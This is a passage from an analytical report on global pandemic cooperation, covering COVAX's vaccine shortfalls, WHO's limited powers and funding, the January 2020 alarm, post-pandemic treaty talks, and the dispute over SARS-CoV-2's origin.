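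COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021. In September its partners cut the forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion, and COVAX ultimately delivered 957 million. The target had been 950 million doses for each of its two groups of members. The poorer, donor-funded members received 833 million, while the self-financing members received about 110 million. Roughly four fifths of the shortfall was therefore in doses for self-financing members, many of which had found vaccine elsewhere.

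COVAX's failure in 2021 was more serious for poor countries than the headline shortfall makes it look, because most of their doses came in the last months of the year. A nurse vaccinated in December had gone without protection through the worst year of the pandemic. COVAX had shipped 1.98 billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, almost reaching its original target two years late. Of those doses, 53 percent were purchased and 47 percent were donated.

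### The evaluations and the critics

Gavi commissioned both evaluations, the second together with its partner agencies. Cooper and colleagues, from the consultancy Itad, covered the period up to the end of 2021. They reviewed documents and delivery data, interviewed people inside and outside COVAX, and studied Brazil, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, India, Senegal and Vietnam in more detail. They graded the evidence for each finding on a four-point scale, based on the number of good sources. Few representatives of the poorer member countries responded to their requests, so the people COVAX most affected are probably under-represented.

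A second evaluation, by RTI International, extended the work to the end of 2023. For the part on buying and sharing vaccine, RTI interviewed 31 people, 30 of them from Gavi, WHO, UNICEF or CEPI. It also surveyed people involved in national vaccination programmes, receiving 133 replies to 826 invitations, and carried out six more country studies. Itad worked on both evaluations, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first. The delivery figures are more reliable than the judgements about how well staff worked together, which rest largely on the staff's own opinions.

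Cooper and colleagues concluded that COVAX's designers had been too optimistic about rich countries and manufacturers. They described COVAX's difficulty in getting vaccine as partly a "failure of international solidarity". They also criticised its planners for involving poor countries too late, and Gavi for saying little in public about the governments and companies that were holding it back. Senior staff replied that public criticism would hardly have moved leaders who faced strong pressure from their own voters. The evaluators thought Gavi had given up on this too easily.

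In December 2021, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called COVAX "a broken promise to the world". MSF and other campaigners argued that COVAX should have pressed companies to share their technology with manufacturers in poorer countries instead of working within the existing market. Cooper and colleagues report this criticism but doubt that COVAX had enough bargaining power early on to impose such conditions. They still think more technology sharing would have increased supply, and their best example is the Serum Institute.

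Gavi defends COVAX by arguing that it achieved more, and faster, than any earlier scheme. Poor countries had typically waited years for new vaccines, but this time the first doses arrived within about three months of the first vaccinations in rich countries. COVAX provided 74 percent of the doses that low-income countries received up to the end of 2023. In modelling that Gavi commissioned, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVAX's doses prevented 2.7 million deaths by the end of 2022, though other modellers estimate that fairer sharing would have saved many more lives.

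The two sides judge COVAX by different standards. It was a great improvement on 2009 but failed to deliver the equal access it had promised. Gavi's claim to foresight is less convincing. Gavi says that hoarding and export restrictions "should be expected" and that COVAX pooled demand in anticipation of them. The evaluators found that Gavi had expected rich countries to buy separately, but not nearly as much or as quickly as they did.

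### How far a government may put its own people first

Governments had cited a duty to their own people in defending their mask policies. Rich countries could make the same argument for vaccines, and they had a further claim to some priority because their taxpayers had paid for much of the research and the early factories, without which everyone would have waited longer. The Trump administration compared its policy to an airline passenger putting on an oxygen mask before helping others. Thomas Bollyky and Chad Bown replied, in a passage that Axios quotes, that "airplane oxygen masks do not drop only in first class".

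Their reply is good, but it does not refute the comparison, since passengers are supposed to help others as soon as their own masks are on. It is hard to say when a country has reached that point, but on a standard based on risk, the duty to share begins at roughly WHO's figure of 20 percent. The life of an unvaccinated nurse matters more than the real benefits a government might cite for vaccinating healthy young adults, such as slowing the spread of infection and letting schools and businesses reopen.

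By this standard, the rich countries' early vaccination campaigns were justified, but much of what they did afterwards was not. They also had good reason to order from several companies in 2020, when any vaccine might have failed, but far less reason to keep their priority with every company once several vaccines had succeeded. By early 2022 they had stockpiled doses for boosters while many people in low-income countries had not had their first dose. India had a stronger case than any of them for keeping doses in the spring of 2021, when a deadly wave was under way and most of its people were unvaccinated. Its case weakened as the wave passed, particularly because COVAX's money had helped to build the manufacturing capacity India was using.

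### Competition, production, delivery and demand

Most of the world would have had to wait for vaccines in early 2021 even with perfect cooperation, because there were not enough doses. Few companies could make the new vaccines to international standards, and almost all of those were already doing so. Novavax, from which COVAX had ordered heavily, had manufacturing problems. Companies did share technology widely, through 150 partnerships by one count in early 2021, but new production lines took time. Competition between governments determined who waited, and restrictions on exporting materials may have lengthened the wait.

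Hostility between great powers had little to do with this competition. The biggest early buyers were the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan, which are all allies, and none had to wish anyone harm to take doses that others needed more. India stopped exports to poor countries with which it had no quarrel. A plan to improve relations between Washington and Beijing would have done little to prevent the early purchases or the halt in exports. Governments lacked an agreement that could hold each of them to its share once its own voters were frightened.

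Late in 2021, weak delivery systems began to limit vaccination more than the supply of doses did. Low-income countries had received enough COVAX vaccine to give 22 percent of their people one dose, but had reached only 9 percent. Gavi had assumed that the World Bank and others would pay to get vaccine from airports to clinics. When too little money came, Gavi approved $775 million of its own in June 2021, but countries had received only a small part of it by the end of the year. Pfizer's vaccine also needed ultra-cold freezers and special syringes. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, officials sent doses to the provinces that already had refrigeration, and could rarely move them again if people there did not want them.

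By 2022 COVAX had more vaccine than its members would take. It negotiated its firm orders down from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion, and 9 percent of its supply still went to waste before reaching any country. At the end of 2023, long after the shortage had ended, only 36 percent of people in low-income countries had received a first dose. Rich countries' purchases cannot directly explain why coverage was still so low by then.

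Rich states' purchases may indirectly explain some of the later weak demand for vaccines. Demand was highest in early and mid-2021, when people were most afraid of the disease and COVAX had the fewest doses to offer. In Senegal, rumours about AstraZeneca's vaccine and suspicion of foreign programmes put many people off, but health officials there also told the evaluators that COVAX's doses had arrived after interest in vaccination had already fallen.

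## What the World Health Organization could and could not do

COVAX could not make its members share vaccine, and WHO had little more power over the states that govern it. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) are binding, and governments adopted them after SARS, an earlier coronavirus, killed 774 people in 2003. But the Regulations give WHO no right to inspect an outbreak and no means of punishing a government that hides one.

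### Powers under the International Health Regulations

A government must assess health events on its territory and notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if an event might become an international emergency. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, is unusual or unexpected, could well spread abroad, or is likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. The government must then keep supplying case numbers, laboratory results and other details. WHO may also gather reports from the press and elsewhere, but it must ask the government concerned to confirm them before acting on them.

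| Matter | What a state had to do in 2020 | What WHO could do if the state did not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a report | Reply within 24 hours with the information it had | Tell other governments what it knew, if the danger was serious enough |
| Expert visits | Nothing | Repeat its offer of help |
| Declaring an emergency | Nothing, though it could present its views | Declare one over the state's objection |
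| WHO's health advice | Nothing, because the advice was not binding | Try to persuade |
| Travel restrictions beyond WHO's advice | Explain them to WHO within 48 hours | Ask the state to reconsider |
| Disputes between states | Negotiate | Mediate, if both sides agreed |

The 24-hour limit for reporting begins only when a government finishes its own assessment, so a slow assessment delays the duty to report. An annex says that countries should be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours, but the article on notification sets no deadline for the assessment.

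Foreign experts could enter a country only with its permission, and negotiating access often took a long time. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), an official review, member states had been reluctant to give WHO more power. They had an economic reason to be wary. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea and cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism.

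### Earmarked money

WHO once relied entirely on its members' dues, which its staff can spend wherever they see a need. Voluntary contributions had risen to 54 percent of its funds by 1990 and to more than 80 percent by the pandemic, according to a WHO paper for its executive board. Over those three decades, the two-year budget grew from $1.4 billion to $5.8 billion, while dues hardly changed.

According to WHO (2021), dues from member states provided $957 million of its budget for 2020 and 2021. That is less than half of what the United States promised Sanofi and GSK in a single vaccine deal. Donors gave another $4.7 billion for specified uses and only $180 million that WHO could spend as it chose.

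These conditions left some programmes overfunded and others underfunded, and WHO could not move the surplus. WHO calls the underfunded areas "pockets of poverty". Short-term grants also led it to hire many people on short contracts, which made it hard to plan its workforce. The Independent Panel judged WHO's precarious funding a major risk to its integrity and independence, though the Panel did not trace any particular decision in January 2020 to a donor's wishes.

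### The alarm of January 2020

Doctors in Wuhan noticed the new disease quickly. On 24 December 2019 they sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to treatment. By 27 December the company Vision Medicals had assembled most of the genome of a virus resembling SARS. The city's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December.

News of the outbreak reached WHO by three routes on 31 December. A public announcement from Wuhan described 27 cases, Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about press reports, and an automated system that scans the internet found a translated article on ProMED, a disease-alert website. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government under the Regulations.

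WHO formally requested verification on 3 January, and Chinese officials briefed it on 44 cases that same day, within the 24-hour limit. On 5 January WHO alerted every government and published its first notice about the outbreak.

China took longer to release the virus's genome. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded it by 2 January and three more laboratories by 5 January, but China's National Health Commission had forbidden them to publish without permission. This account comes from *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation published by the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews, internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings. Commission officials later said that they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to have four state laboratories identify it independently. On 11 January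 Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai published its sequence, and the government laboratories published theirs a day later. Before then, scientists in Thailand had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

Senior Chinese officials warned one another privately on 14 January, then ordered preparations for a pandemic while playing down the danger in public for six more days, according to another Associated Press investigation, *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. On 20 January Chinese experts announced on television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. A small WHO team first visited Wuhan that day and the next.

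By the second day of its divided meeting on 22 and 23 January, WHO's emergency committee had strong evidence of danger. China reported 557 confirmed cases, 17 deaths, and chains of infection in Wuhan that had passed through four generations of patients. An early estimate in the meeting's official record suggested that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others (WHO, 2020). On 23 January, the day Wuhan went into lockdown, Tedros nevertheless accepted the committee's advice to wait. He called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one, Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported.

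Tedros then flew to Beijing. By 30 January, when he declared the emergency on the committee's advice, China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and the virus had spread between people in three other countries. In WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020), the committee said it believed countries could still stop the virus if they detected cases early, isolated patients and traced their contacts. It also advised against restrictions on travel and trade.

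### February 2020 and the Independent Panel

Most governments did little in response. A minority began comprehensive measures in February, but many others waited until March, when they had widespread cases or their hospitals were filling up. Countries at first tested only people who had both symptoms and recent travel from Wuhan, so they could easily miss infections that had begun within their own borders. In early February Tedros warned that orders for masks and protective suits faced delays of four to six months.

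The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month", though it acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight. The World Health Assembly had requested the review, and Tedros chose two former heads of government to lead it, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. The Panel examined published research and WHO's internal correspondence, took submissions from governments, interviewed officials in China and elsewhere, and compared the responses of 28 countries.

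The Panel criticised WHO for waiting until 30 January to declare an emergency, when the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also criticised WHO for warning only that the virus might spread between people, when it could have told countries to assume that it did until evidence showed otherwise. The Panel put much of the blame for this caution on the Regulations, which it found slow, too focused on preventing needless restrictions, and biased towards inaction.

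The Panel was harsher about governments. In its view, they failed to act in February because they did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. The Regulations do not require governments to act once WHO declares an emergency. Some countries acted early, including South Korea, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and New Zealand, and they fared much better. Memories of SARS had led several Asian governments to prepare, and their success shows that the information available in early 2020 was good enough to act on.

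Formal measures of preparedness did not predict which countries would do well. The United States had the highest overall score in the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking, but scored zero on public confidence in government. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 panels and commissions had also produced 16 reports on preparing for the next one, but states had not carried out most of their recommendations.

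WHO delayed its declaration by about a week, and many governments then lost a month or more, so an earlier declaration might have changed little. But WHO's caution may have contributed to their delay, since a minister who wanted to wait in late January could point to a committee of experts that had just decided to do the same.

### Did WHO defer to China?

President Donald Trump accused WHO in May 2020 of colluding with China to hide the extent of the epidemic. WHO's public statements give the charge some support. In January WHO repeatedly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately" and called the country's commitment to transparency "very impressive, and beyond words". On 30 January the emergency committee presented its decision as a gesture of "support and appreciation for China".

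The recordings that the Associated Press obtained are strong evidence against collusion, because people engaged in a cover-up would be unlikely to complain to one another about missing data. In private, WHO officials complained that China was telling them too little to assess the risk. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said that the authorities gave WHO information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. Michael Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, wanted to press harder and worried that others would blame WHO if things went wrong. But the news agency did not release the recordings, in order to protect its sources, so outsiders cannot check how representative these remarks were.

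WHO's defenders reply that it needed China's consent and could get it only by persuasion. It did gain some access: the January visit to Wuhan, the trip to Beijing, and a larger joint mission from 16 to 24 February. Later missions to study the virus's origin also needed Chinese permission. China still took at least two weeks after releasing the genome to provide detailed data on patients. Nobody can know whether open criticism would have brought that data sooner or ended the cooperation.

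The need for access explains WHO's praise of China better than it explains its cautious advice. WHO did not need Beijing's permission to tell other countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people. Tedros could also have declared an emergency on 23 January despite his divided committee and any Chinese objection. The praise also did harm, because governments that relied on WHO did not learn how incomplete its information was. *The Challenges Revealed by COVID-19*, a chapter of Jennifer Welsh's study published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites an argument that WHO's assessments gave secretive states "political cover". It adds that a Director-General has the power to publicly criticize an uncooperative state, but that the use of this power depends on who holds the post.

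Money is a poor explanation for the WHO's deference to China. China's dues were $115 million and America's were $219 million, according to Medical Xpress (2022), so an agency trying to please its largest contributor would have favoured the United States. Gavi was similarly reluctant to criticise rich governments in 2021.

### The American withdrawals

Trump announced on 29 May 2020 that the United States was cutting ties with WHO. Withdrawal required a year's notice, and President Joe Biden cancelled it when he took office in January 2021.

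The Biden administration was friendlier to WHO but did not want it to become much stronger. According to the American Academy chapter, the United States, together with Russia, slowed European efforts to begin negotiating a pandemic treaty in May 2021. American officials favoured graded health alerts and a committee to monitor compliance, but did not publicly support higher dues or greater powers for WHO.

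On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered a second US withdrawal from WHO, which took effect in January 2026. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said that WHO had ignored a warning from Taiwan at the end of 2019. The Independent Panel's chronology does not fit that complaint well. It describes Taiwan's message as a request for more information about media reports, and WHO put its own questions to China the next day.

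WHO had to shrink after it lost its largest donor and other countries then cut their funding. It reduced its base budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. Of the 9,401 people who worked for it at the start of 2025, 2,371 were laid off or left voluntarily. These figures come from 林 (2026), *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on Reuters and the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo. Tedros called 2025 the hardest year in WHO's history. By September 2026 he denied that it was in crisis and ruled out another round of cuts, according to РИА Новости's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

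China promised in May 2025 to give WHO an extra $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later there was no record of any specific payment, according to 林. Even if China pays in full, $100 million a year would replace less than a fifth of the annual cut.

### What states agreed to after the pandemic

The Independent Panel wanted governments to let WHO publish information about outbreaks without their approval and send experts to any country at short notice. It also proposed raising dues to two thirds of WHO's base budget and adopting a pandemic convention within six months. In May 2021, the World Health Assembly set up a working group instead. A year later, governments agreed to raise dues gradually to half of the base budget. Björn Kümmel, who chaired the talks, said there was a "huge discrepancy" between what states expected of WHO and how they funded it.

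WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. WHO sent the changes to governments that September (WHO, 2024) and dates the current version from 19 September 2025. The amendments create a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the existing one, although the emergency committee of January 2020 had asked for an intermediate level below the existing one. They also establish a committee of member states to oversee how countries carry out the Regulations. WHO must help convene this committee within a year of the changes taking effect.

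Governments did not close the gap in the reporting rule. The United States, India and New Zealand proposed requiring a state to assess an event within 48 hours of its national contact office receiving the information, and Russia and Malaysia proposed a similar limit, according to a WHO compilation (2023). In the amended text reproduced by the Council of the EU, the 24-hour reporting deadline still runs from the state's own assessment, even though both the United States and Russia had supported a time limit on that assessment. The amendments also gave WHO no right of inspection, and the United States rejected them in July 2025.

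The Pandemic Agreement followed on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it gives WHO no authority to change national laws or to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans. The Panel had called four years earlier for a convention within six months. By comparison, governments concluded a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the final talks, said that wars and the American withdrawal had repeatedly disrupted them. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), she defended the agreement as less ambitious than many had hoped but better than nothing, because countries can build on it.

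### The bargain over pathogens and vaccines

The Agreement cannot operate yet, because governments postponed its hardest part to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for a fair share of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their pandemic production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

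Both sides have reason to fear giving something and getting nothing back. A country cannot take back a sequence it has shared, so it has the most bargaining power before sharing. At the November 2026 talks, Algeria, speaking for African states, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The African group wants countries or regions to keep control of samples and data until a manufacturer has signed a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Some negotiators answer that manufacturers may obtain the sequences elsewhere. Contracts also take time, and vaccine developers needed the COVID-19 sequence within days.

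States also disagree about how soon they should report a pathogen. Many richer countries want states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying one with pandemic potential. The European Union worries that a government might otherwise not report such a pathogen because it sees no active risk. Other states want to assess the risk first, since a new virus found in remote wildlife may threaten nobody. This dispute largely repeats an older one about when the reporting period should start.

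Negotiators also disagree about whether sharing should be a legal duty and whether benefits should begin before an outbreak becomes a pandemic. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that one delegate from a developing country said they could not accept a duty to share while rich countries refused benefits at the early stages. This detailed account was written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and relies here on unnamed delegates. It also reports outline agreement on assessing risk, notifying WHO, sharing through authorised laboratories and attaching permanent identifiers to samples and data.

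Governments had planned to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2026 but missed that deadline. When two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November 2026, they reaffirmed a new target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). If the Assembly adopts the annex, 60 countries must still ratify the Agreement before it takes effect. The United States, home to Pfizer and Moderna, is no longer a member of WHO, so their vaccine supply may depend on whether the companies choose to sign up.

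## The dispute over where the virus came from

The origin of the virus became a question of blame within weeks, and China, the country others were blaming, held most of the evidence. WHO is still asking for basic records from the Wuhan outbreak, even as governments negotiate how to share samples from future ones.

### Two explanations and the missing records

Scientists and intelligence agencies take two explanations seriously. The virus may have spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, or a researcher may have caught it by accident, in a laboratory or while collecting samples in the field. The fullest public review of the evidence is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), written by an advisory group of scientists known as SAGO.

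The best evidence for an animal origin comes from the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan. About a third of the 174 people known to have fallen ill in December 2019 had a link to the market, and unexpectedly many of the others lived near it. Chinese investigators found the virus in 73 of 923 swabs from stalls, drains and equipment. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, at stalls that had tested positive. The SARS outbreak offered a precedent, because Chinese teams later found that virus in 14 of 18 animals they swabbed at a market in Guangdong province.

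However, no one has found an infected animal from the Huanan market. Samples from 457 animals in and around it all tested negative, though traders had probably removed many live animals by then. Doctors at first treated a link to the market as one sign of the disease, so they may have missed cases elsewhere. An infected visitor could also have brought the virus to the market. The virus's closest known relative, a bat virus from Laos, is 96.8 percent identical to it, which makes it too different to be a direct ancestor.

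The case for a laboratory accident begins with the location. The Wuhan Institute of Virology probably has one of the world's largest collections of bat samples, and some of its scientists had genetically engineered coronaviruses related to SARS. In January 2019 they were working with such viruses at the second-lowest of four safety levels, although researchers had known since 2017 that these viruses could infect people directly. These details come from a report by the office that oversees American intelligence agencies (ODNI, 2023).

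This shows that an accident could have happened, but ODNI had no indication that the institute held the virus or a close ancestor of it before the pandemic. Several of its researchers fell ill in autumn 2019, but their symptoms could also have been caused by colds or allergies.

The virus's genome does not settle where it came from. It contains a furin cleavage site, which helps the virus infect human cells and which its closest known relatives lack. Laboratories have inserted such sites into coronaviruses, but more distantly related coronaviruses have also evolved them naturally. SAGO found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural evolution.

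WHO has asked China for three sets of records that could narrow the possibilities: more than 500 genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and the farms that supplied them, and health and safety records from the city's laboratories. China had shared none of these by June 2025, according to WHO (2025).

### Accusations and trade measures in 2020

The accusations began before any international inquiry into the origin. On 12 March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, suggested on Twitter that the American army might have brought the disease to Wuhan. Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus" a few days later. On 30 April he said he had seen evidence that the virus came from the Wuhan institute, although his intelligence office said the same day that it was still examining the question.

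On 19 April, Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent inquiry. Prime Minister Scott Morrison then suggested giving health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors, which WHO did not have. About a week after Payne spoke, China's ambassador, Cheng Jingye, told an Australian newspaper that Chinese consumers might turn away from Australian wine and beef.

China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs on 12 May and put duties totalling 80.5 percent on Australian barley from 19 May. The same day, it joined the consensus at the World Health Assembly on a resolution asking WHO to help find the source of the virus. In November, China added duties of up to 212 percent on Australian wine.

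China's official reasons for the measures were labelling faults for the beef and unfairly low prices for the barley, and it had opened its barley investigation in 2018. Australia had also angered Beijing that year by keeping the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network. But the ambassador's warning came before the measures, and the call for an inquiry appeared on a list of grievances that the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists in November 2020. The call probably made the measures harsher or brought them forward, even if it was not their only cause.

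China lifted its duties on Australian barley in August 2023 and on Australian wine in March 2024, after relations improved under a new Australian government. By then, other countries that depended on Chinese buyers had seen that a country calling for an inquiry on its own could lose trade with China.

### The joint mission and the refused second phase

WHO and China agreed the terms of a joint mission in July 2020, and the foreign scientists arrived in January 2021, a year after the market had closed. They depended on information that China provided. A review of 76,253 medical files had found no sign of an earlier outbreak, but its strict criteria would have missed milder cases. Staff at the Wuhan institute assured the team that the institute followed proper safety procedures, and the team did not physically inspect it.

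The mission's report in March 2021 did not identify the origin, but it called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The team had too little evidence for that, since nobody had examined the laboratory's records. It could have made the much weaker claim that it had seen no sign of an accident.

WHO then planned further studies that would include laboratories in China. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reports that in late July 2021 Chinese officials denounced the plan as politicised and said they would not let WHO pursue a "conspiracy theory". China continued some scientific cooperation. Its scientists followed one of the mission's recommendations by testing 43,850 stored samples from Wuhan blood donors, and reported no antibodies to the virus from before December 2019. They also told SAGO that 32,479 animal samples from 18 provinces had all tested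 negative, but gave few details of how they had chosen the animals.

Tedros set up SAGO in November 2021 with 27 members. The group met 52 times and published its assessment on 27 June 2025. It concluded that "the weight of available evidence" suggested an animal origin, but could not say where or when the virus had first infected people. It could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had refused requests for audits and staff interviews. The Chinese government proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries instead. In an April 2025 white paper, it said its share of the work was finished and attributed the outbreak to imported frozen goods. SAGO found no evidence for that theory.

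SAGO members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked the group not to list them as authors, and a fourth member made the same request and resigned two weeks before publication. The Cuban member remained an author but objected to evaluating a laboratory accident at all. WHO did not publish the first four members' reasons, so political pressure is only one possible explanation.

Inter Press Service (2025) reported wide criticism that the assessment offered nothing new, and attributed much of this to the data China had withheld. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature in 2026, 23 of the 27 original members restated their position that most peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin and that there can be no certainty without more data. Their term has ended, and WHO has called for new participants.

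### The judgements of intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies can use secret sources that a scientific panel never sees. They have still not agreed.

| Agency | Explanation it favoured | Stated confidence or probability |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies, 2021 and 2023 | Animal origin | Low confidence in 2021 |
| FBI, 2021 and 2023 | Laboratory accident | Moderate confidence |
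| US Department of Energy, 2023 | Laboratory accident | Low confidence |
| CIA, 2025 (undecided in 2023) | Laboratory origin | Low confidence |
| BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, 2020 | Laboratory accident | 80 to 90 percent probability |

US intelligence agencies' confidence levels describe the quality of the evidence, so an agency can judge one explanation more likely but hold that judgement with low confidence. AP's *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab* (2025) explains that the CIA changed its position after reanalysing intelligence it already had. The agency still considered both a lab origin and a natural origin plausible. Counting the agencies on each side would be a poor way to decide the question, because they were largely weighing the same incomplete evidence differently.

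The German estimate looks more precise, but the public cannot check it. It became known only in March 2025, when two newspapers reported it. According to Free Malaysia Today's *German spy agency concludes Covid virus likely leaked from lab* (2025), the BND drew on an intelligence operation and public data, and had indications of risky experiments and safety violations at the Wuhan institute. Fabian Leendertz, who had worked on WHO's 2021 inquiry, said in HIRI's *Fabian Leendertz on the current reporting* that experts first had to examine any new data. WHO asked the American and German governments for the material behind their assessments but had not received it by June 2025. Governments have ordinary reasons to protect intelligence sources, but the United States and Germany, like China, were withholding evidence.

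American agencies did agree in 2021 that China had not developed the virus as a weapon, and that its officials probably did not know the virus existed before the outbreak. If so, officials who suppressed information in the first weeks were not covering up an accident they knew about. The U.S. Intelligence Community said it could give a firmer answer if it learned the specific route by which an animal infected a person, or had proof that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak.

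By 2026 American politicians were also blaming their own officials. James Erdman, a CIA officer, told a Senate committee on 13 May that managers had overruled analysts who favoured a laboratory accident as the explanation, and that the CIA had withheld records from a government task force on which he served. Senators Paul and Johnson (2026) sent his written testimony to the CIA's director and called the conduct he described "deeply troubling". According to Barry's *CIA Whistleblower*, the CIA dismissed the hearing as political theatre. Erdman testified under oath, but he was giving one participant's account of a bitter internal dispute.

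In June the American intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, released a large set of documents. The accompanying announcement, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, presents a laboratory leak as fact and gives no confidence level. Anthony Fauci had led the US government's infectious disease institute. One of the documents, a May 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that the Wuhan institute had the means to produce such a virus. It did not conclude that the virus had leaked or that anyone had engineered it. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* acknowledges this, although the group campaigns for disclosure on the subject.

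Gabbard also accused Fauci of manipulating the agencies' conclusions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that officials had considered Fauci as an outside reviewer but rejected him because of an apparent conflict of interest. Erdman says they still followed Fauci's advice on which scientists to consult. In *Animal spillover?*, Carlson (2026) writes that the publication of Fauci's diaries reopened the argument in July.

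### Why a government withholds evidence

A government deciding whether to open its records must guess what they contain and how others will react. If the Wuhan records cleared the laboratories, Beijing would gain little, because critics might doubt that the records were complete or shift their criticism to the market, where the trade in wild animals was illegal under Chinese law. If the records revealed an accident, China could face claims for compensation, sanctions and anger at home. Keeping them closed brings suspicion in both cases, but a government can withstand suspicion more easily than proof of an accident.

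The U.S. Intelligence Community attributed China's obstruction partly to Beijing's own uncertainty about where an investigation might lead, and partly to frustration that other countries were using the issue to apply political pressure. Others will read silence as guilt, but that gives a government reason to open its files only if it knows it is innocent. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a government is hiding an accident or is afraid to look. The same problem could arise after an AI accident. Each refusal makes outsiders more suspicious, which makes the next disclosure more dangerous for the government.

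This secrecy deprives other countries of knowledge they need to prevent another pandemic. After SARS, Chinese teams found antibodies in civets at a farm that supplied the Guangdong market, then tested breeding farms in 12 provinces. Nobody has published comparable results for the farms that supplied the Huanan market, so officials do not know which farms, if any, raised infected animals. Some of that evidence is lost because the animals are dead, but SAGO thinks stored samples may still exist.

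The uncertainty also affects how laboratories should work today. In 2025 scientists reported that a newly identified bat coronavirus could enter human cells through the same receptor as the COVID-19 virus. According to their biosafety statement, they did the experiments at the second-lowest safety level with added air-pressure controls, and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee had approved them. SAGO advised countries to consider placing such viruses in a higher risk group. This precaution is sensible whatever caused the pandemic, but proof of a laboratory accident would make it far more urgent.

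In *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic*, Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025) defend the animal explanation and see unsupported theories as the obstacle. Wild accusations do give a government an excuse to refuse reasonable requests, but SAGO's requests for laboratory records were still reasonable.

### Cause or symptom?

The United States and China had been in a trade war since 2018, so the quarrel over the virus may have been just another part of their rivalry. An essay in Time takes roughly this view, arguing that the pandemic "accelerated the pre-existing strategic dynamics" between them. The order of events also supports it, since in early January 2020 Chinese authorities stopped laboratories from publishing the genome, before Washington had accused them of anything.

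Blame still played a part in that early secrecy. According to the same essay, local officials were too afraid of punishment from their superiors to report bad news. The blame they feared was domestic, so friendlier relations with Washington would not have removed that fear.

China's later choices are harder to explain by rivalry alone. It admitted the joint mission after nearly a year of American accusations, and its scientists continued to brief SAGO. But it withheld from both WHO and the United States the laboratory and market records that could have shown who was at fault. A government that was only ending cooperation with a rival would have had less reason to share some things and withhold others.

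The dispute therefore resulted partly from bad relations, but it also gave Australia and China a new reason to quarrel. Because of the dispute, scientists who asked for farm and laboratory records were in effect asking Beijing to risk incriminating itself.

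## What game theory and epidemic models say about hoarding

All countries can use the same laboratory record or genome sequence, but only one person can use a vaccine dose, so hoarding doses brings a direct benefit that withholding records does not. Welsh makes a related distinction between coordination and cooperation. States coordinate when they agree on a common rule or standard, such as a format for genetic data or air traffic rules that make everyone safer if all follow them. Cooperation, such as giving up a place in the queue for vaccine, is harder because states must keep contributing to a shared goal even when they are tempted to hold back.

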